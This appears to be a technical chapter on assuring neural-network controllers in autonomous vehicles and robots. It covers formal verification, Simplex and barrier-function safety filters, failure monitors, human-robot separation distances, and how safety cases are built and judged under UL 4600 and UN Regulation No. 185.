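The verifier must prove that *u* never exceeds 1 m/s for any *d* from 0 to 2 m. A quick method computes the range of each neuron separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that *u* lies between −1 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the region at 1 m, where the second neuron switches on. Up to 1 m, the second neuron is zero and *u* = *d*, which is at most 1. Above 1 m, *u* = *d* − (*d* − 1) = 1. The property therefore holds for every distance in the region.

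Larger networks have more neurons that can be on or off, and each one can double the number of cases. Verification tools avoid most of the splitting into separate cases by computing tighter ranges. Researchers compare the tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers again ran the tools on standard hardware to compare their speed and the size of problem they could handle.

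The competition's best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that compute how a drone should avoid another aircraft. Each has five inputs, such as distance and speed, and six layers of 50 neurons, for about 13,000 weights. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can state this property in physical terms, and it covers every such encounter within given ranges of distance and speed.

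The competition has also used much larger networks. Its 2022 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But image benchmarks usually cover only a tiny range of inputs, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to how useful a proof is. A typical proof shows that the network gives one particular photograph the same label even if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. If the pedestrian in the photograph takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by far more than that, and the proof no longer applies.

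Proving that the detector finds every pedestrian would require the specification that Salay and Czarnecki found missing, written in terms of the 3 million inputs from a one-megapixel colour camera. A faster verifier would not provide that specification. Engineers can still use verification to prove narrower properties, such as that the detector keeps finding the person in one image as the brightness varies between 80% and 120%, where only one quantity changes.

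Small controllers suit verification much better, since they have few inputs and engineers can state the limits on their outputs. To prove that the cart avoids people, and not only that it keeps to a speed limit, engineers have to combine the network with a model of how the cart brakes and how people move. They also have to check how the chip that runs the network rounds numbers, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. The proof also assumes that the measured distance is correct. If the sensors miss a worker kneeling half a metre away and report the nearest person at 2 m, the network will behave as proved and command 1 m/s.

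## Limiting what a learned controller can do

Tests cover only a sample of situations, and proofs work best on small networks, so engineers must assume that a large learned controller will sometimes give a dangerous command. They add on-board protections that can overrule it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of these protections as limiting the controller's authority. The controller remains unverified, but it may act only while the conditions that make its actions safe continue to hold.

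Systems that take control to prevent a crash already protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived toward the Arizona desert. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The system needed the aircraft's motion and a map of the terrain but no model of the pilot, so a similar design can restrain a neural network.

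### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify, such as one that only brakes. A runtime monitor chooses between them many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the state the vehicle would reach if it followed that command for one step.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
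4. If it could, the vehicle follows the command. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step is needed because a crash can become unavoidable before the vehicle hits anything. For example, a car that approaches a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. With a 2 m margin, the backup has to take over at least 12 m from the wall.

A monitor that checks only the present state can act too late to help. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested one on driving missions with random faults, such as a planner that heads into a restricted zone. The monitor had a detection rate of 41% and triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, but only 44% of missions succeeded, the same share as with no monitor.

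*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Simplex system built for a small rover that a neural network steers along a corridor. As the rover nears an obstacle, a monitor caps its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The monitor, which runs in an isolated part of the computer, kept capping the speed, and the rover finished the course. These were individual runs, so they don't establish a failure rate.

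Simplex works only if the backup performs as the monitor assumes. If a wet surface halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², a switch at 12 m comes too late, and the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that a provably safe backup can also be difficult to create. Its design accepts an unverified backup and checks the backup's plans on board. The vehicle follows a new command only if it would have a safe escape from the resulting state. Otherwise, it carries out the last escape plan that passed the check.

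Designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. In the traditional design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a way to switch back. The system can switch rapidly between the two controllers if control returns too early, and the vehicle stands idle if it returns too late. The rover in the corridor needs a person to acknowledge every safety stop.

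### Altering the command

A Simplex switch can be abrupt. The car in the example drives normally until it is 12 m from the wall and then brakes as hard as it can. A filter based on a control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) sets out the method, with cars as an intended application.

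Engineers first write a function *h* of the system's state *x* that is zero or positive when the state is safe. At each step, the filter picks the command *u* that is closest to the learned controller's and satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* changes under the command, and *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. *h* is allowed to fall quickly when it is large, only slowly as it nears zero, and not at all at zero, so the system never becomes unsafe.

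For the car, let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the acceleration. A suitable *h* is the distance that would remain, beyond the 2 m margin, after a full stop:

$$h=d-2-\frac{v^2}{2\times 5}$$

The distance shrinks at rate *v*, so the inequality becomes

$$a\le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

With *α* set to 1 per second, the filter applies these limits at 10 m/s:

| Distance to the wall | *h* | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
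|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 22 m | 10 m | 0 (the car may not speed up) |
| 17 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 12 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Sometimes no command satisfies the inequality. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that this can happen when safety constraints conflict with the limits of the brakes or motors. For example, a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² has no safe option if a pedestrian steps out so close that stopping in time requires 7 m/s². Designers have to decide in advance what the system will do in such cases. In the robot-arm filter that Agarwal (2026) describes in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, the arm carries out the unfiltered command, so the filter gives no protection in the hardest situations.

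### Filters on robot arms

Agarwal's filter works with a vision-language-action model. It represents the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and is designed to keep them away from one nearby object, such as a glass the arm might knock over. The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Both filters leave the learned policy unchanged.

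| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Tasks completed without filter | Tasks completed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulation, mostly moving objects | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, physical arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |

The two simulations count collisions differently, so the table can't be used to rank the filters. It does show that both prevent many collisions with little or no loss in the average number of completed tasks. In one group of tasks, though, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter cut task success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some failures occurred because the robot needed a longer plan to get around an obstacle, and a filter can only modify the plan it receives. In Agarwal's tests with stationary objects, the share of runs in which the arm avoided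 the object but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

Neither filter achieves the zero collisions that its mathematical guarantee seems to imply. The guarantee applies to the modelled world, and Wilkinson and colleagues' version holds only if perception never underestimates an obstacle's size. Even in simulation, their filter could not avoid obstacles that the sensors never observed, and it could not always protect an object that slipped in the gripper.

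### When the protection shares the controller's perception

If the car's perception places the wall 5 m too far away, the inequality still holds for the measured distance, but the car can hit the real wall at up to 5.5 m/s. If perception misses the wall completely, the filter passes every command.

Agarwal measured how much protection a filter loses this way, using a simulated object that moved 30 cm during the task:

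| Information the filter receives | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Object's position at the start only | 30.3% |
| Position that the filter tracks by camera | 22.4% |
| Exact shape and motion from the simulator | 18.4% |

In six of 624 runs, the model that identifies the hazard picked the wrong object, so the filter acted on that object instead of the real hazard. The overall collision rate did not reveal these errors. On the physical arm, the policy and the filter both used images from one external camera, so a dirty lens could have impaired both.

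Nesti and colleagues avoid some of this by giving their monitor only lidar data, which it can turn into distances without a learned component. But the neural controller receives the same distances, so if an obstacle's black surface absorbs the laser pulses, neither the monitor nor the controller detects it.

A check with its own sensors can still work when the main perception system fails. In the Tempe crash, a filter that relied on Uber's predictions would have braked no earlier than about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software first placed the pedestrian in the SUV's lane. Volvo's braking system, which Uber had switched off, had its own radar and avoided the collision in most simulations.

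The protection must also be able to override the controller. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes an encounter with animals crossing the road. A rule-based monitor sent a braking request, but the driving software gave its original plan a higher score and kept going. Later braking did not prevent the collisions. A separate monitor, which measured the driving model's uncertainty, never triggered.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

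Unlike a collision filter, out-of-distribution detection, the usual name for detecting unfamiliar inputs, does not need someone to define the hazard. A typical detector summarises each training image as a list of numbers taken from inside the network and learns which combinations are common. It then scores each new image by how far its numbers are from those combinations. If the score passes a threshold, the system slows down, stops or asks for help.

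A novelty detector flags unfamiliar inputs, but unfamiliarity only partly predicts whether a model will fail. *EqC* (2026) argues that a capable robot may handle an unfamiliar scene well and may fail in a familiar one because an object slips. The detector raises a false alarm in the first case and misses the failure in the second. In SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, a monitor of this kind rejected many correct detections of a construction worker.

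*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that image novelty was almost useless for predicting when a driving model would plan badly. One novelty measure scored 0.526, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor trained on examples of bad plans did much better. However, for errors in the planned heading, the direction the car had been told to go was enough to score 0.795, because these errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. A monitor can therefore score well by detecting turns, even if it can't distinguish good plans for a turn from bad ones.

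Another approach is to look for failing behaviour instead of strange images. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a check for erratic movements with a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress. The second check is needed because a robot can move smoothly while doing the wrong thing. Using both checks catches more types of failure but may also increase false alarms.

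*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks activity inside the policy corresponding to facts such as "the gripper is near the bowl". In simulation with one policy, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. The typical alarm came ten steps after the failure began, which may be soon enough to recover a dropped bowl but too late to protect a person's hand.

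The results on a physical arm were much weaker. The main monitors were not clearly better than chance. The best variant caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. When the robot stacked cups, that variant caught every failure with the second cup but none with the first. Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings, since operators stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong. That is plausible, but developers will face the same shortage of recorded failures whenever letting a robot fail is dangerous.

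Even a monitor that matched the simulated result would raise mostly false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 1% of them. A monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate would catch about ten failures and interrupt about 30 successful tasks, so three in four alarms would be false. Requiring several warnings in a row filters out brief false alarms but also misses real dangers. In *EvoEye* (2026), a driving monitor that required ten consecutive warnings detected only 34.7% of unsafe scenarios.

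### Keeping robots and people apart

Factory robots have an older form of protection that does not depend on how the controller works. ISO 10218:2025, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. To let people work near a moving robot, designers can limit the force of any contact or use speed-and-separation monitoring, which requires the robot to slow down or stop before a person gets too close.

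The required distance depends on how far the person and the robot can move toward each other before the robot has stopped. If the robot brakes steadily, the protective distance is

$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+\tfrac12 v_r t_s+M$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_s$ is the braking time, and *M* covers measurement errors and how far someone can reach before the sensors detect them. The table uses a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, 0.3 s of braking and 0.2 m of margins.

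| Contribution | 0.1 s reaction | 0.3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Protective distance** | **1.09 m** | **1.61 m** |

An extra 0.2 s of perception delay adds 0.52 m to the separation needed between the person and the robot. If an engineer sets that distance at 1.09 m without allowing for the delay, the robot can still be moving at nearly 0.6 m/s when the two collide, even if every measurement is exact.

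Learned perception can easily cause such a delay. Agarwal's object detector took about 0.46 s to process two camera views on a laptop-class computer, so the filter runs it only at the start and then uses a faster tracker, which updates the object's position every 0.25 s. A person walks 0.4 m in that time. In the simulated tests, the objects moved at only 5 cm/s, 32 times slower than that person. The results are encouraging for slow objects, such as a glass slid across a table, but they are not evidence that the filter can protect a passer-by.

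Speed-and-separation monitoring works with a learned manipulation policy because the distance calculation doesn't depend on why the arm is moving. The rest of the risk assessment is harder, because an integrator can assess a welding robot's torch and workpieces in advance, but a robot with a general-purpose policy might pick up a sponge or a kitchen knife, depending on the instruction. The integrator then has to restrict the objects the robot may handle or assume it is holding the most dangerous one. The robot's maker may also have to comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation if learned software performs a safety function.

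### Robots that must balance

Brakes hold an ordinary robot arm in place when the power goes off, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. An emergency stop that cuts power to its motors can therefore make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. If a robot 1.7 m tall toppled like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. Real legs would probably buckle first, but a designer still has to keep people out of the area where the robot could land. Adding the robot's height to the protective distance of 1.09 m would give about 2.8 m, which is too much for most shared workspaces.

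*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that no single response is safe for every robot, because stopping at once can be dangerous for one that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with someone. A humanoid might crouch, kneel or put its load down before turning off its motors. But these movements need working motors and balance control, either of which may have failed. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment.

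ISO is developing a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers have to rely on general machinery standards and their own risk assessments. Keeping people out of the robot's work area is the easiest approach to defend, but it removes much of the reason for building a robot that can work where people do.

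### The cost of stopping

When a self-driving vehicle cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping in its lane, pulling onto the shoulder or leaving at the next exit. Stopping in the lane relies least on the sensors and software but may leave the vehicle in fast traffic. Reaching a safer place takes longer and relies more on a system that may already be faulty. The San Francisco robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was pulling over after a collision.

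Whether to stop depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. Suppose that continuing after a genuine alarm causes an injury crash one time in 50, and that stopping prevents it (all numbers here are invented). If stopping in a motorway lane causes an injury crash one time in 1,000, the vehicle should stop only if the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds

$$\frac{1/1000}{1/50}=5\%$$

On a quiet street, where stopping might cause an injury crash one time in 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%. A single alarm setting for both roads would be too sensitive on one or not sensitive enough on the other.

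A monitor's false alarms could cause enough crashes to make a good fleet more dangerous. At the motorway's rate of one injury crash per 1,000 stops, a monitor that stopped a vehicle by mistake every 1,000 miles would cause one injury crash per million miles. Waymo's vehicles are involved in only about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from all causes.

The engineers behind the F-16 system put "do no harm" first among its requirements, then "do not interfere", and "prevent collisions" last. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Robotaxi passengers can't switch off a monitor, but a company whose cars keep stopping for no reason will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold. It should raise the threshold only after measuring how many real dangers the monitor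 would then miss.

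## Building and judging the safety case

A safety case uses claims, arguments and evidence to explain why a vehicle is acceptably safe. Whoever approves the release needs this explanation because the evidence from analysing hazards, training and testing a detector, and adding a runtime monitor may fill thousands of pages.

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than one child in 1,000". Evidence is material offered to support the claim, such as a test report. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence makes the claim believable. Weak cases often have no argument, only a report attached to each claim. If the claim is about driving at night and the report covers 10,000 pedestrians filmed at noon, the mismatch becomes obvious only when somebody tries to write down why the report supports the claim.

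Developers can start from published safety case patterns. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* offers patterns for a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS offers them for a learned component. In 2024 MISRA, which writes guidelines for vehicle software, published *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving*, which adds claim structures for transport services. MISRA's earlier safety case guidelines covered only the case that ISO 26262 requires.

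### A small case for pedestrian braking

The example here is a driverless shuttle that brakes for pedestrians, and **all the numbers are invented**. The shuttle's ODD covers mapped city streets at up to 20 mph, by day or night, in dry weather or rain but not snow or fog.

The company reuses the earlier miss budget, with 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile and one conflict every 50 miles, but lowers the chance of death after a miss from 10% to 1% because the shuttle is slow. The allowed number of misses per conflict is then

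$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02\times 0.01}=5\times10^{-6}$$

The top claim is therefore that, within its ODD, the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian in time to brake in at most one of every 200,000 conflicts. To support this with driving data alone, the company would need 600,000 conflicts without a miss, or about 30 million miles of driving, so it breaks the claim into smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
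|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** engineers have found the important ways in which the function could fail to brake or brake dangerously | Methods with different blind spots produced the list, and road driving now rarely adds to it | Analyses under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, an STPA, and a log of newly found hazards |
| **Data:** the test data represents the people and conditions in the ODD | No person or street appears in both the training and test sets, and the mix matches counts from the route | Dataset audit and street counts |
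| **Model performance:** the camera detector misses no more than one adult in 1,000 and one child in 1,000 throughout a conflict | The upper 95% confidence limit is below one in 1,000 for each group | Four misses among 10,000 adults and three among 10,000 children |
| **Fallback:** a separate lidar channel brakes for at least 199 of every 200 people the camera misses | The channel brakes for any solid object in the path, so it doesn't have to recognise a person | Lidar detected 99.9% of pedestrians in road tests |

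If the last two sub-claims hold, the shuttle misses one person in 200,000 (1,000 × 200). A full case would need more claims, for example about brake failures. The hazard list should also extend beyond pedestrians. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists harm to passengers from hard braking as a risk of an automated vehicle, and a shuttle's passengers may be standing.

#### A defeater and its resolution

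A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. An obvious defeater for the fallback claim is that the lidar may miss the same people as the camera. The 99.9% figure covers all pedestrians, nearly all of whom the camera also detected. The camera missed only seven people in the test data, far too few to show how often the lidar detects people the camera misses.

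The team therefore stages 600 encounters with dummies that the camera doesn't detect. The lidar also misses the dummy in 30 of them, or 5%, and in all 30 the dummy is in dark clothing on an unlit street in the rain. At that rate the shuttle would miss one person in 20,000, which is ten times the limit, so the defeater holds and the fallback claim is false.

The company removes unlit streets in the rain from the ODD. The safety case must then include the sub-claim that the shuttle recognises rain soon enough to leave or avoid those streets. The team stages another 600 camera failures in the remaining conditions, and the lidar misses none. By the rule of three, the lidar's miss rate is below one in 200 with 95% confidence. The team can't reuse the 570 successes from the first round, because it used that round's results to decide which conditions to exclude. The team also has to recount the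 camera's misses within the smaller ODD.

The camera may still fail to detect people in ways that tests with dummies didn't reveal. The safety case should record this doubt and the road data that could settle it. If the case listed only the final 600 successes, readers wouldn't learn why the shuttle must avoid dark streets in the rain, and someone could later add those streets back to shorten a route.

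### What UL 4600 and UN Regulation No. 185 require

UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case that covers the whole product throughout its life, including its maintenance and the company's safety culture. Its most distinctive feature is its long lists of hazards, topics and pitfalls that the developer has to consider. The developer can reject many of them as irrelevant but has to justify doing so. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test.

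Under UN Regulation No. 185, which remains a draft until the end of January 2027, an authority reviews the safety case and can refuse approval. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this is a type approval authority, and that a designated assessor can review the case under the parallel text, GTR No. 26.

| | UL 4600 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
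|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Conditions for a type approval, if it takes effect |
| Help in finding gaps | Lists of hazards, topics and pitfalls | Requirements on scenarios and coverage of the ODD |
| Level of safety | The developer sets and defends its own criteria | At least that of a competent and careful human driver |
| The company's processes | Part of the safety case | A separate audit of the safety management system |
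| Who judges | An assessor independent of the project | The approval authority, after an independent review |
| Tests by the assessor | None prescribed | Confirmatory tests |

UL 4600 is better than the UN regulation at helping engineers notice what they forgot, but the regulation lets someone outside the company reject the safety case. A developer can write the case using UL 4600 and submit it under the regulation, though their different structures may mean extra paperwork.

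#### The content of the case

The UN texts require a description of the system, a safety concept, and claims, arguments and evidence showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* says the description must define the ODD, including the other road users the vehicle will meet. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer should also explain how it defined the competent and careful driver.

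The safety concept explains how the manufacturer found and selected its test scenarios. The regulation, quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires the scenarios to include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. The case must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind the manufacturer's coverage of the ODD. An assessor then judges whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough, including conditions at and beyond the edge of the ODD.

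The fair reading of these paragraphs is that a mileage total is insufficient without an explanation of what the vehicle encountered. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, interprets them to mean that miles driven are not evidence, but real-world testing is one of the required kinds of evidence. The shuttle's case would also fall short under these paragraphs, because it has limits for misses but no target for how much of the ODD the tests must cover.

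The regulation leaves the manufacturer to define "reasonable" coverage and the assessor to judge it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal that would encourage manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but would remove references to statistical methods for deciding sample size. That seems a mistake because, although statistics can't determine which scenarios matter, they can show that 20 successful stops are too few to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000.

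An approval also depends on the driving software staying as it was when the authority judged it. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the framework assumes the software will not change its driving by learning in the vehicle. Duties also extend to suppliers, so a carmaker that buys its pedestrian detector has to obtain enough information about the training data to support its own claims. The supplier may regard that information as a trade secret.

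#### The audit of the safety management system

People can make a product less safe after its safety case is finished, so the authority also audits the company's safety management system, which is its set of processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Sidley's summary of the draft GTR mentions periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed guidance for the audit. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, would check that the safety policy recognises the inherent risks of automated driving, sets objectives, describes the organisation and shows commitment to safety. It would also review the qualifications of people whose decisions affect safety, training plans, and communication inside and outside the company.

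Such an audit would have exposed Uber's lack of a safety plan before anyone examined the software. But it might have missed the cut from two operators to one unless the auditor asked to see the risk assessment behind an actual decision. A hurried auditor may read only the policy document, which takes less time.

Some of the proposed edits would make the guidance vaguer. One would delete a sentence about developing competence through structured training. Another, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would remove "evidence-based" from the description of safety assurance. Guidance can't remove a legal requirement, but it influences what auditors ask for.

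The Netherlands has proposed a further management system for AI that covers data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Authorities would regulate AI through the company's processes instead of re-approving every model update. Auditing how the company handles data makes sense because a pedestrian detector depends heavily on its data. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, a process audit can't establish how many pedestrians the updated model misses.

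#### Confirmatory tests

The authority can also test the vehicle itself. Under a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors would choose scenarios based on the system's features, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. They could run tests in simulation, and could test inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. A good test of the shuttle would start in dry weather on an unlit street and then simulate rain, to see whether the shuttle leaves the street.

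These tests cannot confirm a very low failure rate. Suppose an assessor stages 50 encounters with pedestrians. A shuttle that failed in one encounter out of 100, which is 2,000 times the rate in its top claim, would pass all 50 about 60% of the time. The tests are more useful for checking the developer's evidence. If the safety case predicts that the shuttle will stop 3 m from a dummy and the shuttle stops 1 m away, the assessor has a reason to distrust the simulator that produced hundreds of other results.

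The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade association for carmakers and their suppliers, objects that the draft GTR does not define the confirmatory scenarios precisely and lets each country decide whether to run any. Some vagueness about the scenarios is useful, because a manufacturer that knew exactly what they were could tune its vehicle to pass them.

The association's other complaints are stronger. It points out that the draft doesn't specify auditors' qualifications, how often audits take place or a deadline for decisions, and that it provides no way to appeal. It also argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed. The association has an interest in making this argument because it prefers self-certification, but a shortage of people who understand both machine learning and safety engineering is plausible.

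Regulators have found problems too. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The guidance document might help, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the UN forum could adopt it in March 2027. The guidance is not meant to create new duties, though. Under a proposed introduction summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, its examples would be optional, and assessors would judge each case on its merits.

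### How Waymo describes its case

Waymo set out its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. The company looks for hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. A robotaxi can have reliable hardware and drive well but still cause harm if, say, staff send it into a street where firefighters are working. Under this method, Waymo maintains the case throughout development and service.

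The credibility assessment is the most useful part for an outside reader. Reviewers work down from the top goal to check that the argument is sound, and up from the evidence to check that each result deserves trust. For the shuttle, reviewers working down would ask whether two sub-claims about detection are enough to support a claim about braking. Reviewers working up would ask where the 99.9% for lidar came from, and asking this is what exposed the defeater.

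Waymo's paper describes a method but does not contain the complete safety case for any release. The company's fleet record therefore gives outsiders better evidence of safety than the paper does. A new company without such a record can't ask the public to rely on a description of its method.

### An assessor's checklist

British reviewers have had written guidance since Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021). The shuttle illustrates the defects below, which follow from the failures described so far.

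| Defect | How it could appear | What the assessor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside the ODD | Most of the 10,000 adults come from a city where it rarely rains | How many of them did the vehicle meet in each condition in the ODD? |
| Test data that shaped the design | Engineers chose the final model by its score on the verification set | How many models have you run on this set, and who saw the results? |
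| Independence assumed between redundant channels | The case multiplies miss rates from separate camera and lidar tests | How did the lidar perform on the people whom the camera missed? |
| A claim that nobody could refute | "The shuttle responds appropriately to pedestrians" | What result would make you withdraw this claim? |
| A limit that changes meaning | A limit on missed people becomes a percentage of camera frames | Where is the calculation that connects them? |

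Test data can shape a design even if no test image enters the training set. Suppose a company has 20 candidate models, each of which really misses 1% of pedestrians, and it tests them all on the same 1,000 people. Each should miss about ten, but some will miss fewer by chance. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically miss about five, and the company will report a miss rate half the true one. Related models tend to miss the same people, which makes the effect smaller. The company can avoid the problem by testing its chosen model on a fresh test set that nobody used before the choice was made.

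Claims that no evidence could refute are easy to overlook because they sound like good intentions. For example, nobody can refute "The tests provide reasonable coverage" until the manufacturer adds a metric and a target. The assessor can then look for a combination of conditions that the tests missed.

### The case against safety cases

Because of confirmation bias, a team whose job is to show that a vehicle is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argued that analysts should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

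The best-known example is the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

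Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and treated its safety case as paperwork. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. A developer with millions of uneventful miles could easily assume its vehicles are safe for the same reason.

The Nimrod accident does not show that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had done the work and recommended keeping the method in a shorter, clearer form called a "risk case", a name meant to direct attention to what could go wrong. A safety case also leaves a record of the reasoning, so investigators could see exactly how that reasoning had failed.

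A second criticism is that the developer usually supplies the evidence. The shuttle's developer chose the streets, recorded the people, labelled the images and decided what counted as a miss. An assessor can find every argument valid and still approve a dangerous vehicle if someone left failed tests out of the file.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby apply lessons from systems such as aircraft flight controls to AI safety frameworks. They worry that developers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories to justify predictions about an AI system's behaviour. They also warn that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods don't scale to that level.

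The shuttle shows why the lack of a theory matters. Engineers can use physics to explain why a sound brake that stopped the vehicle yesterday will stop it today, but they have no comparable explanation of why a network that detected 9,996 of 10,000 adults will detect the next one. The claim that it will therefore depends on the next adult resembling those in the sample. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend assurance cases, which include safety cases, because they expose gaps like this.

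### Possible remedies

**Explicit doubt.** Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, counters confirmation bias by making developers search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case, and record how they resolved each one. In the shuttle's case, one defeater led to a better test and a smaller ODD. But a team can appear thorough by listing 50 weak defeaters and dismissing them all. There is little controlled evidence on whether teams that use defeaters build safer products, so support for using them rests mainly on reasoning and engineers' experience.

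Companies also have a legal reason to keep their doubts out of the safety case. The industrial partners in SMIRK were nervous about liability, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in lawsuits. That protection might make companies more candid, but it would make it harder for an injured pedestrian to prove that a company knew about a danger.

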